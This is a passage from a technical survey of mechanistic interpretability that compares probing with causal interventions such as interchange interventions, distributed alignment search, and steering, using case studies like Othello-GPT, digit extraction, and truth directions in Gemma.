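| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a alone | 9 | 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 18 |
| nothing the output uses | 6 | 6 |

An experimenter who checked only whether the output changed could not tell the first four rows apart.

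In practice the predictions rarely hold for every pair, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (base–source pairs where network and algorithm agree after the swap) / (all pairs tested)

*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a general statement of the theory, uses this score to measure how closely an algorithm abstracts a network. The score differs from ordinary accuracy because the target is the algorithm's output after the swap, which may be the wrong answer to the base prompt. It also has to be compared with a baseline. If the only outputs are "yes" and "no" and the algorithm predicts a change for half the pairs, a swap that does nothing scores 0.5.

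Geiger and colleagues tested BERT and a recurrent network on judging how one sentence relates to another, using sentences with many words like "every", "no" and "not". BERT got 88% of new examples right and the recurrent network 46%. The hypothesised algorithm works out how matching phrases, such as the objects of the two sentences, relate to each other, then combines the results. They took 1,000 examples, tried the swap on all million ordered pairs, and searched for the largest set of examples in which every swap gave the predicted output. For almost every type of phrase, this set was sizeable for BERT and much smaller for the recurrent network.

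Geiger and colleagues also trained probes to predict the relation between the object phrases. The probes succeeded at nearly every location they considered, even after correcting for selectivity, but the swaps worked at only a few of those locations.

### Learning the subspace for a variable

The 2021 method maps a variable to whole hidden states, but a variable may share its neurons with others. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that takes two inputs p and q, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two neurons:

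h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Setting p to its source value should turn the answer to "true". But swapping h₁ alone gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false", and one might conclude that the network has no separate representation of p. In fact p lies along a direction that runs across both neurons. Rotating the axes by 20 degrees gives new coordinates

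y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = p and y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = q

If we swap y₁ and rotate back, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the answer is "true".

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns such a rotation by gradient descent. For a rotation matrix R, the hidden state after a swap is

h* = R⁻¹[m ∘ Rh(source) + (1 − m) ∘ Rh(base)]

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry and m is a list with ones for the coordinates assigned to the variable and zeros elsewhere. The coordinates marked zero keep everything the hypothesis doesn't mention. Training keeps the network frozen and adjusts R to bring the network's output after each swap closer to the algorithm's.

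Geiger and colleagues first used DAS on a small network that compares two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. With eight coordinates for each of the two variables, which record whether each pair matches, IIA in the first layer was 1.00. Assigning the variables to individual neurons gave at most 0.73. An alternative algorithm that only stores the first object scored about 0.5. These scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs and come from the data used to train the rotation.

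Their second network was a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace for the relation between the two words with an IIA of 1.00. But Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside this subspace and found a part that encoded the identity of the first word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace therefore represented the two words separately, and later layers could still work out the relation from them. In the network that compares pairs, the same check gave an IIA of only 0.51, so that network seems to compute whether the objects match.

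The sum has the same ambiguity. If L held a and b separately and a later layer added them, every swap of L would still give the result predicted for a + b. Similarly, on the Dallas prompt, a subspace that switches the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" might represent the city rather than the state. One way to check is to take the source activations from a prompt that identifies California without naming a city.

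### Price ranges in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended the method to learn the number of coordinates as well as the rotation. They applied it to Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. They prompted Alpaca to answer "Yes" only if an amount of money lay between two prices, and it answered correctly 85% of the time.

The researchers compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly, so they give the same ordinary answers but can give different answers after a swap. Suppose the question in the base is whether $1.00 lies between $2.00 and $7.00, and the question in the source is whether $5.00 lies between $3.00 and $8.00. One algorithm checks whether the amount is above the lower bound, then whether it is below the upper one. If the result of the first check comes from the source, this algorithm outputs "Yes",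 because the source passes that check and $1.00 is below $7.00. Another algorithm computes the midpoint of the range and measures the amount's distance from it. If the midpoint comes from the source, it is $5.50, and $1.00 is $4.50 away. That is more than half the width of the range, so this algorithm outputs "No".

| Intermediate variable | Best IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
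| Amount is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| The same, and amount is below the upper bound | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The boundary checks clearly fit better. The representations also carried over to new prompts. A rotation trained on the range $5.49 to $8.49 scored 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on $2.51 to $5.51. Another, trained with "Yes" and "No", scored 0.83 when the instruction asked for "True" and "False". On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, IIA was still 0.71 for the two-variable algorithm, which suggests that Alpaca makes the same checks even when its final answer is wrong.

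As a control, Wu and colleagues trained the method on a model of the same design with random weights. The score reached up to 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer. It fell to zero on every test of whether the result carried over. Without those tests, 0.69 might have looked like a partial success.

### The dormant-pathway illusion

DAS selects a direction because swapping it has the desired effect, but the model might not use that direction on ordinary prompts. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed how this can happen.

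Suppose the neurons inside a feedforward block have two coordinates. The first is 1 on the Dallas prompt and −1 on the Oakland prompt, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is 0 on both prompts, although a positive value would make the model more likely to answer "Austin" and a negative value "Sacramento". The states are (1, 0) for Dallas and (−1, 0) for Oakland. Swapping either coordinate or both between the prompts has no effect on the answer.

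Now swap along the diagonal v = (0.71, 0.71), which has length one. The Dallas state's projection on v is 0.71 and the Oakland state's is −0.71, so

h* = (1, 0) + (−0.71 − 0.71) · (0.71, 0.71) = (0, −1)

The second coordinate is now −1, a value that neither prompt produces, and the answer moves towards "Sacramento". The swap has used a difference in a coordinate that doesn't affect the model's output to activate one that is normally inactive. Feedforward blocks have many dimensions that don't affect their output. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its neurons' activity have no effect on what it writes.

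Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the Mary and John task, where the model must pick the name that occurs only once. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names, first inside a feedforward block that the original circuit analysis had found unimportant, then in the residual stream. The table shows how much each swap reduced the correct name's score lead over the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name scores higher on average.

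| What they swapped | Reduction in lead | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feedforward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction within it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without the part the block's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction within it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without the part later components ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

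Swapping one direction in the feedforward block has a large effect, although swapping the whole block slightly favors the right name. Most of the direction's effect also disappears when the experimenter removes the part of it that doesn't change the output. The direction in the residual stream passes the same check. Makelov and colleagues add that dormant pathways could explain why editing a model's weights can change a fact at layers where causal tracing doesn't find it.

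*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), by the developers of DAS, rejects the word "illusion". They argue that changing 4.2% of answers is a very poor result for a model that gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so DAS had failed to find anything in that block. Makelov and colleagues had defended their use of scores by arguing that several components often share a signal, so one that moves the score nearly halfway matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. Either way, the low rate of changed answers doesn't explain why one direction has more effect than the whole block.

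The reply also argues that the check can reject a direction the model really uses. Hidden states normally vary along dimensions that later components ignore, so such a direction may have a large ignored part too. Wu and colleagues demonstrate this on Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which copies a number x to its output. Its three neurons hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The third neuron carries x, and swapping its value from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives an output of 5. The output depends only on the hidden state's component along (0, 2, 1), and the part of the third neuron's direction that lies along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this shorter vector gives only 1.8, so the check would reject the third neuron.

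However, the result depends on the vector's length. If we rescale it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do, the same swap gives 5 and the third neuron passes the check. So rescaling does not widen the gap, although Wu and colleagues expected it to. The diagonal through the first two neurons also passes, because this network's output depends on only one direction. The toy network is therefore too simple to show whether the check works.

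Both groups recognise that a dormant pathway can be described as two pathways that cancel, much as x − x + x equals x. Wu and colleagues regard such a pair as a real feature of the network. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that nearly every feedforward block between two communicating components contains a pair that matters. Either way, pathways that cancel on every ordinary prompt provide no evidence about whether the model uses a representation. The whole-component comparison is therefore worth making whenever a learned direction seems to work.

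### The non-linear representation dilemma

DAS rotates the hidden state, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the general version, in which a learned invertible function takes the rotation's place. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this function can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets these assumptions:

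1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output can result from some hidden state.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that each hidden state identifies its input. An unrestricted map can therefore recover the input from the hidden state, compute the algorithm's variables, and store them in separate coordinates. After a swap, the map has to convert a new combination of variables back into a hidden state. By the third assumption, it can return one that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The map then computes the algorithm itself, so the test reveals nothing about how the network solves the task. Pimentel, a co-author, had made a closely related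 argument about powerful probes in 2020.

The experiments suggest that the problem also arises with maps that aren't ideal. Sutter and colleagues used invertible neural networks as maps and repeated the test on networks that compare pairs of objects. IIA fell sharply in the third layer when the maps were rotations, but it was nearly perfect in every layer with the more flexible maps, so the variables no longer appeared to be in particular layers. With the flexible maps, IIA exceeded 80% even when the tested networks had random weights.

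They then tested Pythia models of four sizes on a version of the Mary and John task. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. But the flexible maps scored 100% on all four sizes before any training. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. The most complex map scored nearly perfectly on this model throughout training, while the rotation's score roughly followed the model's actual performance.

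An experimenter could respond by allowing only linear maps. The theorem then no longer applies, but the conclusion depends on the network encoding the variables linearly, which is part of what the experiment was meant to test. The theorem's assumptions can also fail, since some models cannot produce every output.

A better safeguard is to test the map on kinds of input it wasn't trained on. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't show that one can learn the map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the map on different sets of names, IIA was low. The random model in the Alpaca study failed in the same way, while Alpaca's representations generalised to new price ranges. This test rules out maps that have memorised their training examples, but it doesn't give a principled limit on how complex a map may be.

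### Comparing methods on a benchmark

DAS is one of several ways to choose what to swap. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared it with swapping neurons, principal components (the directions of greatest variation), sparse-autoencoder features, and whole hidden states. A trained mask determined which neurons, components and features to swap.

One test uses addition with carrying. To add 17 + 25, the algorithm carries a one and gets 42. Replacing that carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is zero, should change the answer to 32. In another test, the variable is the country a city is in. Swapping it should change answers about the country but not about the language or continent. In the multiple-choice tests, the variable is the position of the right answer in the list of choices.

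The table gives IIA in percent for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Answer position, simple questions, Gemma | Answer position, science questions, Llama | Country of a city, Gemma | Carry, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 79 (96) | 74 (84) | 57 (67) | 52 (66) |
| Neurons | 56 (76) | 69 (82) | 50 (64) | 52 (64) |
| Principal components | 55 (74) | 72 (83) | 51 (62) | 47 (61) |
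| Autoencoder features | 48 (57) | 55 (67) | 48 (56) | 41 (60) |
| Whole hidden state | 43 (69) | 47 (72) | 49 (57) | 35 (46) |

DAS did best overall, as expected, since it is the only method here that builds its directions from the algorithm's predictions. Its lead was often small, and other methods sometimes scored higher. For the carry in Gemma, the best-layer score was 37% with DAS and 46% with autoencoder features, though *MIB* describes all the Gemma results on this task as no better than chance.

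Autoencoder features usually did worse than ordinary neurons. This is evidence against using them to locate a variable researchers already have in mind, but not necessarily against using them to discover new ones. Swapping the whole hidden state can work perfectly when only one variable matters, but it can't change one of two variables in the same place without changing the other. For this reason, in Gemma's best layer on the simple questions, it scored 100% for the answer's letter but 69% for its position.

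The benchmark excludes prompts that the model gets wrong, so a high score gives little information about the model's errors. These scores date from April 2025, and *MIB* has a public leaderboard for newer methods.

### Several algorithms can fit

The weak results on the carry may mean that the models don't carry when they add, or that they encode the carry in a form that linear methods miss. A low score counts against the algorithm and the map together, and doesn't show which is wrong.

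More than one algorithm can score highly on the same network. In Alpaca, the algorithm with one boundary check and the algorithm with two both scored well. These two are compatible because the first is a coarser description of the second, but other algorithms that fit equally well may have incompatible intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for the finding that many algorithms can match the same network. Wu and colleagues accept that even a perfect IIA may not identify the only correct abstraction.

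IIA also usually compares only the final outputs. Getting "Sacramento" after swapping in California therefore doesn't show that the answer depends on a separate encoding of the capital. Testing for that dependence requires a second intervention.

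## Cases where reading and causal tests were run on the same model, from 2022

A probe and an intervention can disagree because the model encodes something it doesn't use, or because researchers applied one of the tests to the wrong part of the model. To find out which, they need to run both tests on the same model, preferably on a task whose intermediate facts they can compute exactly, which is easier with board games and arithmetic than with questions about cities and capitals.

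### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a straight line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves such as "E3, D6". The model was never given the board or the rules. One copy was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It can't have memorised the games, because a copy trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves did almost as well, at 0.02%.

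Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, compared with about 27% on a copy of the model with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on the random copy. The researchers then adjusted the model's hidden states by gradient descent until the probe predicted a different disc on one square.

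If the altered board allows five legal moves, an ideal model should give those moves its five highest scores. Li and colleagues counted as errors any illegal moves among the top choices and any legal moves missing from them. The model averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edit worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, where average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so it can't simply have steered the model towards a memorized game.

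Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. The model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so its colour depends on a combination of two bits, whose disc it is and whose turn it is, that a linear probe cannot compute from the bits themselves. When they relabelled the squares as mine, yours or empty, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of them correctly. Adding the probe's direction for the desired label to the hidden states then reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the gradient method.

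The reading and causal tests agree, but only because both groups edited several layers. When Li and colleagues changed a disc at one layer, the next layer could change it back, since attention at that layer still reads the unedited states of earlier moves. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit enough layers before the predictions changed. A researcher who edited a single layer might have concluded that the model doesn't use its representation of the board.

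The board representation doesn't explain all of the model's play. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the logit lens often gave all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes first recovered the whole board. Perhaps the model uses a shortcut when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. But editing the board representation late in the game still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model seems to use the board representation as well as the shortcut. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) cites this work as evidence that Othello-GPT combines a real board representation with "a variety of brittle heuristics".

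How brittle it is depends on the training data. Li and colleagues had also trained a copy on championship games, of which they had far fewer. Its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and even the best probes got 9.4% of squares wrong. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested models of both kinds by forcing them away from their top-ranked moves. The one trained on random games still produced near-perfect games, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that a model recovers the structure of its world only as far as its training data require. Experts avoid most legal moves, so their games provide little evidence of what the rules allow.

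Yuan and Søgaard (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned similar features of the board, which could be matched to the real board with up to 99% accuracy. This is good evidence about what the models encode, but it doesn't answer the objection about detours, which concerns how reliably a model's moves follow from what it encodes.

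### Extracting a digit

The board is something Othello-GPT needs. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, the probes found quantities that the model looked as if it needed. The task is to write a number N in base B and report the digit in position D, counting from zero on the right. For example, 300 in base 16 is 1 × 256 + 2 × 16 + 12, so the digit in position 1 is 2. A formula gives the same result:

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

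Here B^D is 16. Dividing 300 by 16 gives 18.75, which rounds down to 18, and dividing 18 by 16 leaves a remainder of 2. This suggests that a model might compute B^D, then the quotient, then the rounded quotient, and finally the remainder.

Three ten-layer transformers, which differed only in their random seeds, learned the task for numbers up to 999 and bases up to 30. They got 99.83% of answers right for combinations of number and base that were not in the training data. The prompt gives N, B and D in that order, so the position of D is the first at which the model has all three. Linear probes at that position found every step of the formula except the last. Their R², the share of the variation a probe explains, was 1.00 for B^D and 0.96 for both quotients. Probes decoded the final digit near the top of the model, at the positions that produce the answer, with an R² of 0.94.

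A regression on N, B and D explained only a quarter of the variation in B^D and half of the variation in the quotients, so the probes were not just relying on the inputs alone. But many of these quantities could also be decoded from the untrained network, sometimes nearly as well. For the quotients, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained network's R² and 1.

The first causal test blocked attention from the answer positions to the position of D, one layer after another. Counting from layer 0, accuracy changed as follows:

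| Layers blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% |
| 0–1 | 73.1% |
| 0–2 | 55.9% |
| 4–9 | 99.8% |
| 2–9 | 91.0% |
| 1–9 | 35.1% |
| all | 32.1% |

The model depends most on what it reads in layer 1, when the state at D has been through only one layer, but the quotients are most decodable after more layers. This mismatch is inconclusive because the quotients are already fairly decodable early on, and blocking later layers did some additional damage.

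The second test, a swap, replaced what the answer positions read from the position of D, at every layer, with what they would have read there in a run on another prompt, the donor. It left the rest of the original run unchanged, including the hidden states at D. Suppose the original prompt asks for digit 1 of 300 in base 16, so the answer is 2. The donors in the table are made-up examples, but the percentages are measured.

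| Donor differs in | Example of a donor | Donor's answer | Kept the original answer | Gave the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | digit 1 of 500 in base 16 | 15 | 100% | 0% |
| B | digit 1 of 300 in base 10 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| D | digit 0 of 300 in base 16 | 12 | 0% | 99.84% |

The first two swaps had no effect. If the answer positions read a quotient from D, both swaps should have changed the answer, because 500/16 and 300/10 are not equal to 300/16. The quotient could be a backup that the model does not use while it has N and B from elsewhere, but a model that mixed the two sources would probably have made some errors when they conflicted. The answer positions seem to take only the digit position from D.

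The results of a search for a smaller circuit are consistent with this. The circuit kept about a fifth of the attention connections and still got 93.4% of answers right. N, B and D reached the answer positions by mostly separate routes, and 17 of the circuit's 18 connections between positions were the same in all three models.

*Represented Is Not Computed* concludes from this only that the quotients decodable at D are not what that route carries to the answer. The model may still compute a quotient at the answer positions, since the experiments did not analyse the computation there in detail. This might explain why the quotients appear at D, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, and weights that compute a quotient where the model needs it could also compute one elsewhere. Training can also favour features that only later tokens need.

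### Places where information has no effect

A representation can matter at one layer but not at another. In the bracket models of Sharma and colleagues, depth and distance help determine where the attention head attends, but they are not needed after that. The probes and the first edits both used the output of the last layer. The researchers also corrupted an opening bracket and restored clean hidden states at the closing bracket. Restoring a state from before the attention step repaired none of the errors, while restoring one from after it repaired all of them. The second result was guaranteed, because the rest of the computation then runs exactly as in the clean run.

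Removing eight distance directions at the last layer lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5, presumably because the random directions overlapped with whatever encodes the next bracket. Removing distance directions from the vectors the attention head compares lowered the share of attention on the matching bracket by 0.78, from nearly 1. The probe decoded distance poorly. Its predictions correlated at 0.35 with the true distances, and their squared error was larger than that of always guessing the average.

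As in the bracket models, a single attention link was usually essential in small models trained on subject–verb agreement. Blocking the link from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the work was split across two layers, and the researchers had to block both.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, also found the reverse mismatch in an image model. They trained a 12-layer transformer to count black shapes on a grid. The model has one token for each image patch and an extra CLS token, from which it reads the answer. They replaced the middle-layer state of the shape in a one-shape image with the state of the same shape in a two-shape image. The model then answered "two" for the one-shape image.

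In the middle layers, swapping the shape tokens changed the model's answer, yet probes could recover little about the total from them. In the last layers, probes on these tokens were over 90% accurate, but swapping them did not change the answer. Probes could already decode the total from the CLS token in the middle layers, but swapping that token changed the answer only in the last layers.

Attention explains the last two results. A shape token can influence the answer only if attention later copies something from it to the CLS token, and near the top few or no attention layers remain to do this. In the middle layers, information is still arriving at the CLS token and can override a swap.

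The weakly decodable tokens are harder to interpret. The probe, trained on 750 images, had to choose among ten possible counts, while the swap only had to change the model's answer from "one" to "two". Information too weak to identify the exact count could be enough for that. Swaps between images with more shapes support this interpretation, because they often moved the count in the right direction without reaching the right number. In one case, a token from an image with three shapes raised the answer from one to two. A probe given an easier task may well decode more from these tokens.

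### A truth direction with a partial effect

*Decodability is Not Causality* tested Gemma 2 9B by giving it factual statements, telling it to answer deceptively, and asking whether each statement was true or false. Along a probe direction at layer 20, a true statement scores higher than a false one 98% of the time. Removing the whole direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers, so the answers depend partly on it.

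The study then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to ask which parts of the direction are responsible. If w is the probe's direction, and feature i has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, the probe's reading is approximately

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

One way to rank the features is by how closely they align with the probe, measured by the size of w·dᵢ. Another is by the gradient, which is how much a small change in fᵢ would change the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings share only about 12% of their top features.

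| Removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

Alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is. A well-aligned feature with a strength of zero contributes nothing to the reading, and removing a different set of 16 features, chosen by both alignment and activity, changed 17.6% of answers. But inactivity can't fully explain why removing the most aligned features changed fewer answers than removing the shared ones, because removing the most aligned features shifted the probe's reading about three times as much. Some of what the probe reads therefore seems to have little influence on the model, at least on this task.

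The study also reports that when removing the shared features changed the model's answer, the change was almost always from "True" to "False" (86 of 90 cases), and it takes this consistency as a sign that the features are causal. But the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so there were few "False" answers to change. Removal changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones, so it still changed "True" answers more often, but the difference is smaller than the counts suggest. It also didn't make the model more honest, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These results all come from one layer of one model.

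### Answers that the model doesn't give

Sometimes a probe gives the right answer when the model gives the wrong one. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested language models on questions about cause and effect in which the prompt contradicts common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a linear probe on ordinary questions and applied it to 80 questions that contradicted common sense. Across models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe was right at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own "Yes" or "No" answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time.

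Ding and Zhang take this to mean that the models encode the answer and fail to express it. Their causal evidence comes from Qwen2.5 7B, at layer 27, close to the output:

- Removing the main direction in which paired prompts differ ("does A cause B?" and "does B cause A?") reduced the difference between the model's predictions for the two prompts by 96%. Removing a random direction had no effect.
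- Changing the hidden state's value along that direction moved accuracy by at most 2.5 points.
- Replacing the whole hidden state with one from a matching common-sense question corrected 57% of the 42 wrong answers they tested.

The first result is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers chose the direction along which paired prompts differ, so removing it makes the pair more alike. LEACE, which removes all linear information about a label, reduced the difference by only 22%. Much of the information along the direction may therefore be about something other than the answer. The last result shows that another prompt's state can supply a right answer, but not that the model could have used the right answer in its original state, because the swap replaced that state.

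The probe may also have relied on the wording of the questions, because the direction of causation in the main test is partly confounded with question format. Ding and Zhang acknowledge this and rely on a more controlled set of prompts to rule it out. On those prompts, both the probe and Qwen2.5 14B itself were right every time, so the results support the probe but don't reproduce the gap between its accuracy and the model's. When they left two related types of prompt out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of them was only 8%, while the model's was still 100%.

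Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy depended on the answer format. It was 26% when the model had to state whether one thing caused another, and 99% when it had to choose between two arrows labelled A and B. If both questions test the same knowledge, the model can use information in the second that it seems not to use in the first. If a model doesn't use a representation on one kind of prompt, that is weak evidence that it doesn't use it on other kinds.

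A model can also answer wrongly even when its output scores show which answer is right. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a simple example in which the score for "Yes" is always 0, while the score for "No" is −1 when "No" is right and −2 when it isn't. The model always says "Yes" because that score is higher, but the score for "No" still shows which answer is right. Adding 1.5 to the score for "No" would fix every error.

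One can check for this by comparing a probe on the final hidden state with a probe on the scores of the candidate answers. Ravulapalli and Chadha did so for 193 errors that a fully trained Pythia-1.4B made when asked which job the prompt assigned to someone. They found no detectable advantage for the hidden state, but the samples were small and both probes performed poorly. Still, the same comparison on Ding and Zhang's questions would show whether the models lack a way to express the answer or have a strong bias towards the familiar one.

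### Readable early in training

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, asked whether a model can encode something before it starts to use it. The study used Pythia models of six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At eight points in each model's training, Xun trained a probe for the right answer on four kinds of task, then steered the model with the probe's direction at one layer. Xun measured how much steering changed the right answer's score relative to its nearest rival, and compared this with the effect of random directions of the same length.

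The probes were nearly perfect from training step 1,000 at every model size. The models' own answers improved much later, especially in the larger models. Steering had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training step. It made the answers worse in four cases, all within the first 2,000 steps, and better in one. Xun concludes that models become readable before they become steerable, and that the output depends less and less on the variable the probe reads.

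The first conclusion is reasonable for this kind of steering. Xun defends the simple edit as the most direct test of whether a direction that is good for reading a model's activations is also good for changing them, and reports that stronger steering didn't help. The second conclusion doesn't follow.

The size of the push may have affected the results. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the typical size of the hidden state's component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training. A push of length one was about 26 times the typical size at the start and less than half of it at the end. The early pushes may have been too unnatural to help, which could explain why some did harm, and the late ones may have been too weak. Xun divides the effect of a push by this typical size, finds a ratio of at most 0.11% at the end of training in the three largest models, and takes this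 as a sign that the output does not depend on the variable. But the ratio shrinks as the typical size grows, even if the push has the same effect.

The measurements were also noisy. The largest average effect in the study was 0.016, below the noise floors of about 0.029 and 0.033 for the two largest models. Under Xun's rule, an effect below the noise floor is unresolved, which doesn't mean it is absent.

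The edit also changed only one layer. Othello-GPT uses its board representation, but single-layer edits were not enough to show it. The self-repair that McGrath and colleagues measured could also hide an effect. The model may also use the same information in another direction or at another token position, as the digit models do with N and B.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also steered Pythia models on their job-assignment task by adding a vector half as long as the hidden state. The vector pointed from the model's wrong answer towards either the right answer or the answer the probe had decoded. The table shows how many of Pythia-1.4B's errors each direction corrected.

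| Training step | Errors | Towards the right answer | Towards the probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

By step 8,000, this model was already about as easy to steer towards the right answer as it ever became. Steering by the probe improved later, perhaps because the probe chose the right answer more often. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, steering towards the right answer kept improving, from 98 of 214 errors corrected to 159 of 182, so Xun's order of events may hold there to some extent.

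These results don't directly contradict Xun's, because the task is different. But they show that a small push at one layer can't rule out that Pythia models use what a probe reads. A successful push of this size also doesn't establish that the model normally uses the direction, as the steering of refusals in Gemma showed.

It is also unclear what the early probes detected. Their accuracy was nearly perfect at step 1,000, when even the smallest model could barely have learned the tasks, and might have come from the words of the prompt. The study has no earlier checkpoint, so it doesn't show how accurate the same probes would be on an untrained model.

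### The cases side by side

| Case | Decodable? | Effect of the intervention | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, board | Yes, up to 99.6% of squares | Predicted moves follow the edited board | Legal moves depend on the board, and the edits covered several layers |
| Digit extraction, quotients at D | Yes, R² of 0.96 | None when the donor differs in N or B | The answer positions get N and B by other routes |
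| Brackets, depth and distance | Depth fairly well, distance poorly | Little at the last layer, but a large effect on where the head attends | The first edits came after the head had run |
| Brackets, matching bracket | Yes, almost perfectly | Blocking the attention link costs 97 points | The link is almost the only source of the answer |
| Truth direction in Gemma | Yes, 98% of pairs ranked correctly | Removal changes 18% of answers | The model uses some of the features the probe reads more than others |
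| Counting, shape tokens in middle layers | Weakly | A swap changes the count | The probe needs the exact count, while the swap needs only a trace of it |
| Counting, shape tokens in last layers | Yes, over 90% | None | Little or no attention is left to carry the count to the CLS token |
| *Causal Tongue-Tie* | Yes, at least 96.9% | Changing one value does almost nothing; replacing the whole state corrects 57% of errors | A bias towards the familiar answer, and a probe that partly reads the question's format |
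| *Lagged Coupling* | Yes, from step 1,000 | Nothing clear in 43 of 48 cases | Undetermined: the push was small, at one layer, and hard to tell from noise |

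## Testing whether one fact is needed to compute another, from 2024

To test whether fact B inside a model depends on fact A, an experimenter changes the representation of A at one layer, runs the remaining layers, and measures both B in each later layer and the final answer. In the Dallas prompt, A is the state and B is its capital.

If the capital never forms, or a different capital forms, B seems to depend on A. But other causes can produce the same result.

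### Ruling out other explanations

The directions for A and B may overlap. Suppose the probe for Austin reads hidden states along w, the direction for Texas is d, and w·d = 0.2. Subtracting 7d from the hidden state lowers the probe's reading by 1.4 before any further layer runs. Since layers only add to the residual stream, later readings may also be lower, even if the model computes the capital as before. The experimenter should therefore measure B immediately after the edit and check how far the edit alone would move the probes for later layers. If the overlap is large, the experimenter can make the edit perpendicular to the directions those probes use.

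The reverse test changes B (the capital) where it is already readable and measures A (the state) in the layers above. If the model derives the capital from the state, changing the capital should not change the state. If each edit damages the other fact about equally, overlap or general damage is more likely than dependence.

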